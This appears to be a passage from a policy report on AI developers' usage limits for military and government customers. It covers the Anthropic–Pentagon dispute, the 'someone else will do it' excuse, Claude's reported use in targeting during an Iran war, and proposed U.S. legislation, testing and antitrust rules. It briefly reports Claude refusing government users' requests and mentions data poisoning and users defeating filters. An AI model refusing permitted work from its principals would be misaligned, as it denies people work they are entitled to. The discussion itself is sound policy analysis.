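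If the managers keep *p* + φ(*a*) constant, sales don't change, so stronger safeguards require a lower price. The managers then do best by making α*W*(*a*) − φ(*a*) as large as possible. This expression doesn't depend on demand, and competition works only through demand, so competition doesn't change the safeguards they choose. A supplier in a competitive market loses more customers when it behaves well, but it also earns less from each of them, so each loss matters less. In the model, these two effects cancel out.

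The result fails if the supplier can't cut its price. A regulator might have fixed the price, or competition might already have reduced the profit on each unit to $2, so a $3 discount would lose money. The most ethical suppliers then have to copy less ethical ones or lose money. Dewatripont and Tirole suggest shielding such suppliers from intense competition, rather than weakening competition policy in general.

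Anthropic was in a similar position with the Pentagon, because no discount could make up for a ban that Hegseth's January order ruled out. The theory therefore gives little reassurance about customers that reject a limit whatever the price, and more about ordinary businesses, which might accept a safeguard they find annoying if the model is cheap enough.

Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, doubt even the general result. They argue that markets convey suppliers' values imperfectly, and that competition lets less ethical suppliers push out highly ethical ones. Both pairs of economists agree that competition can push out the most scrupulous suppliers, but disagree about how often it does.

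### When the excuse works

Even if a market allows ethical behavior, people can behave worse when they believe someone else will do the harm if they don't. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested this by offering people money to let a mouse die. The figures below come from an earlier working paper by Falk and Szech (2017).

In the first version, each of 124 participants decided alone whether to take €10 and have one healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and save it. 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, and if any member took the €10, all eight of the group's mice would die. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, and every mouse died. Participants learned afterwards that the animals were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise all have been killed.

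Falk and Szech explain the difference by how likely people thought it was that their own choice would decide the outcome. If *u* is the value of the money to someone, *c* the moral cost of causing the deaths and *q* the chance that the choice is decisive, the person takes the money when

*u* > *q* × *c*.

A developer could reason in the same way. If a contract is worth $200 million to it, and it would pay $500 million to avoid causing the harm, it should accept if it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that refusing would stop the work. Two identical developers could therefore both refuse because each expects the other to refuse, or both accept because each expects the other to accept. If both accept, each is right that the other would do the work, but only because both expected it.

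Participants' beliefs fit the explanation. Those who put their chance of being decisive ten percentage points higher were 8.4 points less likely to choose the money. Of the 17 people who guessed that nobody else in their group would choose it, only one did. But about 18% of those who saw no chance of being decisive still refused the money. They gave up €10 for mice they expected to die anyway, which is roughly what Amodei's stated grounds would require.

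The participants who doubted that they could save the mice were right. If everyone had behaved as people did when alone, the chance that all eight members of a group would refuse was 0.54 to the eighth power, or less than 1%. The excuse therefore caused few additional deaths. The mice would almost certainly have died anyway, because the rules required only one willing person, just as a customer needs only one willing supplier.

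A second experiment replaced the mice with a children's cancer charity. When deciding alone, 39.7% of participants kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups where a single selfish choice canceled the whole donation, 58.3% kept the money. When group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, 72.1% kept it, including almost everyone who chose after someone else had done so. Only two of 30 groups in that version made the donation.

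AI developers also decide one after another and can often see what their rivals have done. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. If that was true, the companies that had already agreed made it harder for later ones to believe that refusing would achieve anything.

### Social norms and the excuse

A strong social norm may weaken the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. In their working paper *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) compared people who could prevent a selfish action by refusing to take it with people who knew that another participant could take it if they refused. Being replaceable made people more selfish only when no social norm classed the action as immoral. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) more cautiously describe the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits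 the excuse.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that a norm may not be enough. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade canceled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In some markets each person could make only a limited number of trades, so refusing to trade reduced the total. In others, any one person could make all the trades that the rest turned down.

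| Rule of the market | Participants who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|
| One trade each | 16% |
| Three trades each | 32% |
| Any one person could make all 15 trades | 83% |

On the least profitable trades, the buyer and seller had only about €0.20 to share. Most people still tried to make these trades when others could take their place, although they considered doing so about as inappropriate as people in the other markets did.

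Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether a few unscrupulous traders were responsible, which would be the closest parallel to the selection effect. Trade was just as high in groups made up entirely of people with middling moral views. People who were led to expect that many others would trade traded more themselves. The main danger in this market was that ordinary participants lowered their own standards, as in a race to the bottom, not that business moved to the least scrupulous traders.

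The excuse may work even when the facts stay the same. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) surveyed about 2,400 Germans about choices such as whether to fly or take the train from Munich to Paris. Some also read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In preliminary results, such statements made people more likely to choose the cheaper, more polluting option.

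These experiments involved individuals and small sums, while managers, lawyers and investors all influence a company's decision. Still, the results suggest that a developer should be suspicious of its own forecast that a rival will serve the customer if it refuses, because that forecast makes a profitable contract feel harmless. The temptation to believe it is probably weakest for uses that every developer condemns, such as biological weapons, and stronger for the analysis of purchased data, which has no settled legal or industry rule.

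### What happened when polluters sold their plants

In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied American firms that sold polluting factories under environmental pressure. The buyers faced weaker pressure, as a permissive AI developer might, and pollution did not fall after the sales.

The sellers benefited anyway. They promoted their environmental policies in calls with investors, earned better ratings for social responsibility, and spent less on complying with regulations. They also kept some access to the plants' output, because the buyers tended to be their suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners. In a research brief, Duchin and colleagues report that most of these patterns did not appear when firms sold clean plants, which suggests that environmental pressure explains them.

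The study is evidence that withdrawing can be useless, but weaker evidence that it makes matters worse. Total pollution didn't fall, but the published summary doesn't report a rise. An earlier version by Duchin and colleagues found that pollution per employee increased after the sales, which might mean that the new owners ran the plants less carefully or that they employed fewer people.

An AI developer that turns down a contract doesn't hand its model to a rival, so replacement should be slower than when a factory is sold and keeps running. Still, the study is a warning against judging a developer by its reputation, because a company's record can improve while the harm continues under another name and the company still profits from it. Google may have come close to this in 2019 if, as it told employees, its successor on Project Maven ran some of the work on Google's cloud.

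### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The counterargument is that a careful supplier should keep serving such customers and restrain them. To do that, the supplier has to know what its model is doing, and the Iran war suggests that Anthropic did not.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after the government's orders against Anthropic. Fox News ran a segment on how the American military was using AI to strike Iran's missile launchers. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

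One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Nothing made public so far establishes that Claude helped choose the school as a target or had any part in the strike.

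In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such cases, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Anthropic's contract allowed this kind of work as long as humans made the decisions. Even when a customer respects all of a supplier's limits, the supplier can be unable to find out whether its model contributed to a disaster.

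The pace of the strikes adds to the doubts about limits that rely on human approval. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, although officers may have had much longer to review each target, since many can work at the same time.

This is a poor test of OpenAI's approach, because Anthropic was already leaving and could never see how the Pentagon used its models in the way OpenAI says it can. A fair test would be whether, after a similar strike, OpenAI could answer the question that Amodei could not. Even if it could, secrecy rules might keep it from telling the public.

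### Can a limit work without driving the customer away?

In some documented cases, a supplier's limits have stopped a government from doing something, at least temporarily. For example, Claude has refused requests from government users, but the public record doesn't show that any of the blocked tasks was harmful.

The D.C. Circuit majority counted those refusals against Claude. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to restrain a customer while serving it, because officials see a filter that blocks their requests as a product that doesn't work. The more often it blocks them, the more reason they have to switch to a permissive developer. A limit can therefore survive either because the customer agrees with it or because the customer has no good alternative. Unit 8200 apparently had an alternative, so Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance led the unit to move its recordings rather than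 delete them.

No comparable public case shows an army or police force giving up a harmful project because an AI supplier's rules forbade it. Such cases may still exist, because journalists are unlikely to hear about a project that an official never proposed after reading the contract. The Pentagon's fight to remove Anthropic's last two limits is indirect evidence that those limits mattered. OpenAI's arrangement is too new and too secret to provide stronger evidence.

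### What each position has to assume

The four positions depend on different assumptions about replacement and enforcement.

| Position | Assumption about replacement | Assumption about enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse uses that are wrong | None, if the aim is to avoid taking part. If the aim is to reduce harm, substitutes must be scarce, slow or worse at the task | The developer can keep its model from reaching the customer through resellers |
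| Serve, and limit from inside | A less careful supplier would otherwise do the work | The developer can detect and block misuse, and the customer will tolerate it |
| Accept any lawful use | Enough suppliers will agree that the government doesn't depend on one that won't | Courts, Congress and inspectors can find and stop illegal uses, including secret ones |
| Bind both by law | Customers can't escape the law by switching to another supplier or an open-weight model | Lawmakers act in time, and officials obey |

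In the Pentagon's case, the evidence on replacement weighs against refusing as a way to reduce harm, since other developers took over nearly all of Claude's classified work. Under the break-even formula, when the replacement rate is close to 1, serving leads to less harm if the strict developer would prevent even slightly more than its rival. But the evidence on enforcement is thin, and a developer that can't see or block misuse may prevent no more harm than its rival does. If replacement is as complete and enforcement as weak as they look, refusing and serving lead to about the same amount of harm, and the developer is mostly deciding what it is willing to take part in.

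The answer can depend on the use. Refusing does the most good when the developer's model is clearly better than any substitute at the disputed task, as Mythos may have been at cyber defense. Serving does the most good when the developer controls its own filters and the customer can't send a blocked request to another model. A developer could accept most of a customer's work and decline the few uses it can't police. Anthropic asked for this arrangement, and Google did something similar when it left the drone-swarm contest but kept its Pentagon contract, though only Anthropic needed the Pentagon to write its refusal into the contract.

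A public refusal also reveals what the customer wanted, an effect the formula leaves out. Few Americans had reason to think about the government's use of AI on purchased data before Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over it. If a refusal leads more developers to regard a use as plainly wrong, Bartling and Özdemir's results suggest that they may be less willing to excuse it on the grounds that someone else will do it. But punishing a developer for refusing can have the opposite effect. R Street Institute warned that the government's treatment of Anthropic shows the rest of the industry that safety limits are negotiable under enough pressure.

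## Which rules could weaken the effect?

A customer gains from rejecting a strict developer's limits only if it can avoid them by going elsewhere. Congress could remove that gain by restricting what the customer may do with any model. Safety tests could exclude careless suppliers, and developers could agree to consult one another before taking work that one of them had refused. A government can also end the selection effect in a worse way, by refusing to buy from any strict developer.

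### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 already applies to autonomous weapons, whichever developer supplies the software. The current version, from January 2023, requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This need not mean manual control. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual National Defense Authorization Act, quotes a congressional analyst's example in which a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own.

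Senior officials generally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or deal with domestic surveillance. It also covers weapons but not software that helps people choose targets. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that armed forces have already used such software in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that neither policy nor law has dealt adequately with the danger to civilians.

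The directive is also only internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. On June 5, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 text, but a contract that refers only to current policy would loosen if the directive did.

Congress has so far mostly demanded information. The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 defense act also requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver. Lawmakers would therefore learn only afterwards that the Pentagon had relaxed its limits.

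### Limits set by Congress

A statute would let Congress, not the Pentagon, decide which uses of AI are allowed. The main 2026 bills restrict the Defense Department's own use of AI, so the limits would apply whichever developer it chose, and even if it ran an open-weight model itself. The department could no longer do the forbidden work by switching suppliers, which would break the third link of the selection effect.

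Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on March 17, less than three weeks after the government's orders against Anthropic. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* followed on June 2. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed then introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. All three would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons, and Gillibrand's would also bar it from choosing nuclear targets. The bills differ more on the two uses that Anthropic refused.

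| Sponsor | Surveillance in the US | Autonomous weapons | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No AI to monitor, track, profile or target people without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", whatever the source of the data | No lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision | The secretary may waive the weapons limit for up to a year at a time |
| Gillibrand | No AI to link Americans' records across datasets, map their movements or contacts, or give them risk scores | No autonomous weapons except certain defensive and non-lethal systems | Cyber defense, specific threats to the department, and consent |
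| Coons and Reed | No AI to monitor, track, profile or target people without a warrant | No lethal force without appropriate human judgment | Surveillance that follows "applicable provisions of law"; anything another statute allows |

Gillibrand's bill comes closest to forbidding the project that worried Amodei. Its surveillance clause covers the use of software to identify the person behind a location trail. The bill also bars the department from using AI on purchased or leaked data if the main purpose is to get around legal protections. Responsible Statecraft quoted a supporter who called it misleading to suggest that the bill would "prohibit" military AI, and the text does allow many military uses, including weapons that attack only targets a person has selected.

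The exception in the Coons–Reed bill is much wider. If the law lets the Pentagon buy and analyze location data without a warrant, the analysis arguably follows "applicable provisions of law" and may continue. On that reading, the ban permits the same uses as an any-lawful-use contract, and a customer would still have a reason to avoid a developer with stricter terms.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is also looser on weapons than her office (2026) suggested when it described the bill as a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. The text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which nearly repeats the directive's undefined standard.

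Other Democrats proposed rules on human control, including Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* and, in the House, Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*.

### The fiscal 2027 defense act

These proposals are most likely to become law through the annual defense act, because Congress passes one almost every year. Before the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its version, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected the base text to include her limits, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

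The committee approved its draft on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. The draft goes into more detail on weapons than the directive does. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft also tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it is not meant to keep the technology out of war.

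The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the department a year to update its own policy, including procedures for identifying which commanders are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

Other disputes then affected both versions. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that a motion to take up the Senate bill failed on July 14 by a vote of 50 in favor to 46 against, short of the 60 votes it needed. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats blocked it because of the war in Iran. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, after deciding to attach an unrelated measure on voter identification.

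By September 18, the House and Senate were about to negotiate a single text, and the Senate could enter those talks with only its committee's draft, according to POGO, a group that monitors government spending. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging lawmakers on October 22 to include limits. The House committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no agreed text. The limits therefore remained proposals in late October, and the chambers' most important difference was how much to leave to the Pentagon.

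### Would legal limits weaken the armed forces?

The main military objection, made in Small Wars Journal (2026), is that adversaries may not accept the limits the United States adopts. Swarms of cheap weapons could operate faster than commanders can respond, and restraint that only slows American forces could lead to more harm. The article argues that "unilateral restraint is not arms control" and that international limits should come with verification and penalties for cheating.

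This is a serious argument about weapons, but it has little to do with domestic surveillance. A U.S. ban on tracking Americans doesn't give a foreign army an advantage on the battlefield, although officials could argue that it makes spies inside the country harder to find. Gillibrand's bill is meant to address that concern by allowing the use of AI to identify specific, credible threats to the department's people and sites.

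The bills also leave room for fast defensive weapons. Coons and Reed's review requirements exempt supervised systems that intercept sudden attacks. Slotkin would allow a waiver in extraordinary circumstances if a weapon erred no more often than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. If trained operators picked the wrong target in 20 of 1,000 tests, for example, a weapon could qualify only if it did so in 20 or fewer. This standard addresses Amodei's doubts about reliability more directly than a permanent ban, though it depends on realistic trials and good records of human mistakes.

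A statute can also become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let detailed rules expire after one or two years, which would force it to look at them again.

The bills cover only the Defense Department, which includes the NSA but not the FBI, immigration agencies or local police. If Congress barred the Pentagon from analyzing purchased data, another agency could still do so, and the work would move to a different customer instead of a different developer. A law on the data purchases themselves would cover more agencies. The House passed such a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate never approved it.

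### Safety tests before classified use

Procurement rules that require every supplier's model to pass the same tests could break the fourth link of the selection effect, in which the work goes to a less careful developer. A customer could still replace a strict developer with a permissive one, but the new supplier's model would have to pass first.

Under Gillibrand's bill, for example, the defense secretary would classify certain uses as high-consequence, including support for lethal targeting, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of people in the United States. Before any such use began, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system in realistic conditions, reviewed its legality, recorded its known weaknesses and given operators a way to shut it down. The system would also need usage logs and continued monitoring. Congress would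 normally get 15 days' notice.

Suppliers of the most advanced models would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering that someone had stolen a model or tampered with its training data, and within seven days of discovering a serious vulnerability or worrying new behavior. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. If these rules had been in force in February, officials would have had to deal with the warnings about Grok's weak safeguards and exposure to data poisoning before using it for high-consequence work.

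The existing law is weaker and slower. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires a Pentagon team to create a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major systems by January 2028. Hegseth's January order set a deadline for permissive contract terms almost a year before the assessment standard is due. In June, the president told the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing within 120 days so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

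Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no minimum level of performance. They also worry that the definition of a major system covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. A targeting tool for 40 officers could fall outside that definition, even though its mistakes would be far more serious than those of an office assistant with 100,000 users.

The people who evaluate a model should not depend on the people who want to deploy it. The Senate committee's draft gives much of the testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the programs it tests. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's proposed funding by two-thirds. Congress could instead require tests by outside experts with security clearances, but the Pentagon would still control their access.

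The obvious objection to these rules is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Hegseth's strategy puts it. New models appear several times a year, and a slow review could leave the armed forces with an old one. But the Pentagon already puts models through long security reviews, so it could run many of the safety tests at the same time.

Less frequent tests would save time but weaken the floor. Under the Coons–Reed bill, an approval would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". A developer's models can change greatly in that time, so officials would have to decide when a new version counted as a different system.

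Tests also can't replace limits on use. A model that links location records accurately, keeps good logs and follows its operators' instructions might pass every test, and those same qualities would make it better at mass surveillance.

### Telling Congress what the contracts allow

Outsiders can't judge whether work has moved to a less careful supplier if they don't know the contract terms. In a July 6 letter, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of the Pentagon's contracts with the eight companies it announced in May. She wrote that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the department had disclosed only that the contracts allow all "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

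Several of Warren's questions bear directly on the selection effect. She asked whether the eight contracts were identical, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic. The answers would help show whether Anthropic lost its work because of its limits or because of its quarrel with the government. She also asked how officials decide which model to use for a task, and whether they compare models' accuracy first. Those answers could show whether the most sensitive tasks were going to the model that refused least.

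Warren gave the Pentagon until July 20 to reply, but no reply is publicly known. A single senator in the minority has little power to compel one. Congress could make disclosure automatic by requiring the Pentagon to send the defense committees any contract term that limits, or removes limits on, high-consequence uses of AI. It could model this on the rule for weapons waivers, which requires an unclassified explanation but lets the Pentagon put sensitive details in a classified annex.

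The classified annex addresses most of the concern officials might raise that an enemy could exploit knowledge of what American systems will refuse to do. Committee members who learn of a troubling classified contract can't tell the public about it, which is a harder problem. Disclosure therefore helps only if they are willing to use their power over budgets and laws.

### Requiring any lawful use

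Hegseth's January order is the opposite kind of rule. It weakens the first link by ensuring that no Pentagon supplier forbids a lawful use. Civilian agencies could adopt the same approach. The Financial Times reported in March that the General Services Administration had drafted contract guidance requiring AI companies to let the government use their models for any lawful purpose.

If every agency adopted this standard, a strict developer would have to drop its limits or lose the whole federal market. Sensitive customers would then no longer switch suppliers over usage terms, so the selection effect would disappear. But nobody would be safer, and in the earlier worked example, universal permissive terms caused slightly more harm than complete sorting.

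Supporters can reply that the standard leaves limits to people whom voters can remove. Any new law would also apply to every contract at once. If Congress banned the use of AI to track Americans through purchased data, even the most permissive contract would exclude the tracking, because it would no longer be a lawful use. The standard is therefore much easier to defend alongside strong statutes than on its own. The order already applies, but most of the statutes that would set those limits are still bills.

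A developer can also accept an any-lawful-use clause and keep its technical safeguards. OpenAI accepted the standard and says it kept control of its filters. A procurement rule could require agencies to leave such filters on except after a documented review. This would preserve some protection even where contracts add no limits of their own.

### Protecting suppliers that decline

A ban on retaliation would aim to stop the government from making strictness ruinous for developers, which would slow a race to the bottom. A developer that risked only the disputed contract, and not its sales to everyone else, could more easily keep its limits. The ban would not bring a customer back to a strict developer.

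Four technology trade associations argued for such protection in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit. They said the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding without following the steps Congress prescribed, including 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. They warned that if an agency can do that, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk.

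The associations also described how the dispute affected companies that had no part in it. Contractors that had used Claude to help build products for the government had to work out from social media posts and changing official statements whether to rebuild them.

Rosen mentions that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids, which would have been milder. Congress could state in law that a supplier's refusal of a contract term is not, by itself, evidence of a supply-chain risk. Agencies could still buy elsewhere, but they would need evidence of a technical danger or hostile intent before restricting what contractors could buy for themselves.

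For now, protection depends mainly on the courts, which have issued conflicting rulings. The D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning supplies the best objection to stronger legal protection. Officials may honestly fear that a supplier that disputes its terms will fail them in a crisis, and a company could use a retaliation lawsuit to delay its own removal. A law can address both concerns by letting the Pentagon stop using the product at once, while putting the wider penalties on hold until a court has considered them. The supplier would keep its other customers in the meantime.

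### How governments avoid undercutting one another

The Australia Group coordinates export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and its members are 42 countries and the European Union.

Suppose Germany refuses to license the sale of a large fermenter to a foreign laboratory because it suspects a weapons program. Germany notifies the other members. If the laboratory then tries to buy essentially the same fermenter in Japan, a no-undercut rule requires the Japanese government to consult Germany before it grants a license. Japan may still approve the sale, but it has to hear Germany's reasons first, and the buyer can't go from country to country unnoticed.

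The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members, applies a similar rule to dual-use nuclear goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and other dual-use goods, has a weaker rule. A member may, without consulting anyone, approve a sale that another member refused in the previous three years. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, it must then notify the other members, normally within 30 to 60 days, but the buyer may already have the goods by then. The notice could embarrass a government that often undercuts others, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to prevent a particular sale.

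None of these arrangements can force a member to refuse a sale. In 2001, Russia supplied fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear plant over the objections of most other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Consultation works best when members have the same fears and little to gain from the sale.

### A no-undercut rule for AI developers

Developers could copy the stronger version. A participating developer that refused a sensitive customer would send a neutral office the customer's name, the use it had refused and its reasons, but nothing about prices. If the customer then asked another participant for essentially the same use, the office would put the two developers in touch. The second could still accept, perhaps because it had better filters or the first had misunderstood the request. The notice could expire after a few years, because models and laws change.

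Such a rule would make replacement slower and less certain, which would weaken the third link. It would also undercut the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway, because each developer would know that a rival had to pause before taking the work.

How much consultation weakens the effect depends heavily on how many suppliers take part. In the earlier example, a customer had eight other suppliers to try, each with a 70% chance of refusing, and the chance that at least one would accept was 94%. If consultation led all eight to act as one, with the same 70% chance of refusing, that chance would drop to 30%. If only six joined and the other two decided for themselves, it would be 66%.

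Those two outsiders could change a developer's decision. In the example based on Falk and Szech's experiment, a developer accepts a contract if it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that refusing would stop the work. That chance is 70% when all eight suppliers are in the agreement, so the developer refuses, but it falls to 34% when two are outside, and the developer accepts.

Defining "essentially the same use" would be harder for AI than for a fermenter. A customer could describe a surveillance project to the second developer as data cleaning, or sign a general contract that doesn't specify a use. The rule would therefore work better for specific projects, such as the drone-swarm contest that Google left, than for broad agreements with the Pentagon. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a developer can't tell a rival about a classified request unless the government allows it.

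A skeptic could add that a few companies should not decide together what an elected government may buy. Limiting the rule to consultation partly answers this objection, because any member could still supply the government. But if consultation usually ended in a joint refusal, it would be a boycott in practice, and boycotts by competitors are suspect under American law.

### The antitrust obstacle

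The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may refuse a customer for its own reasons, but an agreement among developers to refuse that customer can be illegal, and the customer can sue for three times its losses. The no-undercut rules for exports don't have this problem because they are agreements among governments.

Good motives are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would endanger public safety. In 1990, it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city government paid them more. Unlike the lawyers' boycott, an AI no-undercut rule would concern how customers use a product and would not set prices. A court might therefore weigh the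 rule's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright, but few developers would want to be the first to test this in court.

AI developers already have reason to be nervous about sharing refusals. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The case is not about military customers, and its claims may fail. But a formal system for sharing refusals would give plaintiffs much clearer evidence of an agreement than public statements do.

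Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, in effect, that safety work did not need to wait for one. A waiver for safety talks might not cover a joint refusal to serve customers, which restrains trade more directly. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

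Regulators might issue guidance that lets developers share technical facts, such as how users defeat a model's filters, but not customers' names. Developers could then improve their safeguards together, which would help with the fourth link, but each would still have to decide alone whom to serve.

Another route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. But the government would have to approve the agreement, and it is unlikely to approve one that makes its own purchases harder. Companies can more safely ask Congress for a common limit, because courts generally protect joint lobbying, even by competitors.

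### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

Outside testing could reduce the differences in safeguards between strict and permissive developers. But the reported terms would not require a company to consult a rival before accepting work that the rival had refused. It also matters that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google is one of the Pentagon's suppliers for classified work, and Meta has released open-weight models.

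A safety group complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Its defenders could answer that the Australia Group is also informal and has no treaty behind it. To match that group, the Paris Call would need a specific list of what members control and a duty to act when one of them refuses a sale.

### Where the rules fail

The measures have different weak points, depending on who the customer is, how secret the work is and whether an open-weight model can do it.

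| Measure | If the customer writes the rules | If the work is secret | If an open-weight model is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Fails, since the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it | Weak, though Congress must hear of waivers | Still applies to the weapon |
| Statutory limits | Can hold, if Congress and the courts are independent of the customer | Weak without inspectors who can see the use | Hold for agencies the law covers |
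| Safety tests and disclosure | Weak if the customer chooses the tests and judges the results | Work only through cleared testers and committees | Hold if they cover models the agency runs itself |
| Protection from retaliation | Depends on the courts | Weak, because the supplier may not see the evidence | Protects the supplier but doesn't restrain the customer |
| No-undercut rule | Weak if the government can punish members | Fails if developers can't share the request | Fails |
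| Paris Call | Fails for governments that did not sign | Weak, since incidents may stay classified | Weak, since developers can't see how people use downloaded copies |

In the American case, "the government" is more than one customer. The Pentagon wrote both Directive 3000.09 and the any-lawful-use order, but it can't repeal an act of Congress. The president can veto a bill, however, and Trump said he would sign no other legislation until he received the voter identification bill. In a country where the ruler controls the legislature and the courts, a domestic statute would do little to restrain the police or army. Export controls and developers' own refusals would matter more there, even though the buyer might find another seller.

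Secrecy weakens every measure in the table because each depends on somebody noticing a breach, which is more likely when there are records. Without them, officials could truthfully report that they knew of no violation. The logs that Gillibrand's bill requires would let an inspector reconstruct months later which model analyzed whose data, as long as the inspector had clearance and the agency had not exempted the program.

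Customers can use open-weight models to avoid agreements among developers, but not to avoid rules on users. If Congress forbade the Pentagon to track Americans with AI, the ban would cover a downloaded copy of Nvidia's Nemotron as well as ChatGPT. Violations using the downloaded copy would be hard to detect, though, because no developer would be monitoring its use, and no company would have a contract to cancel.
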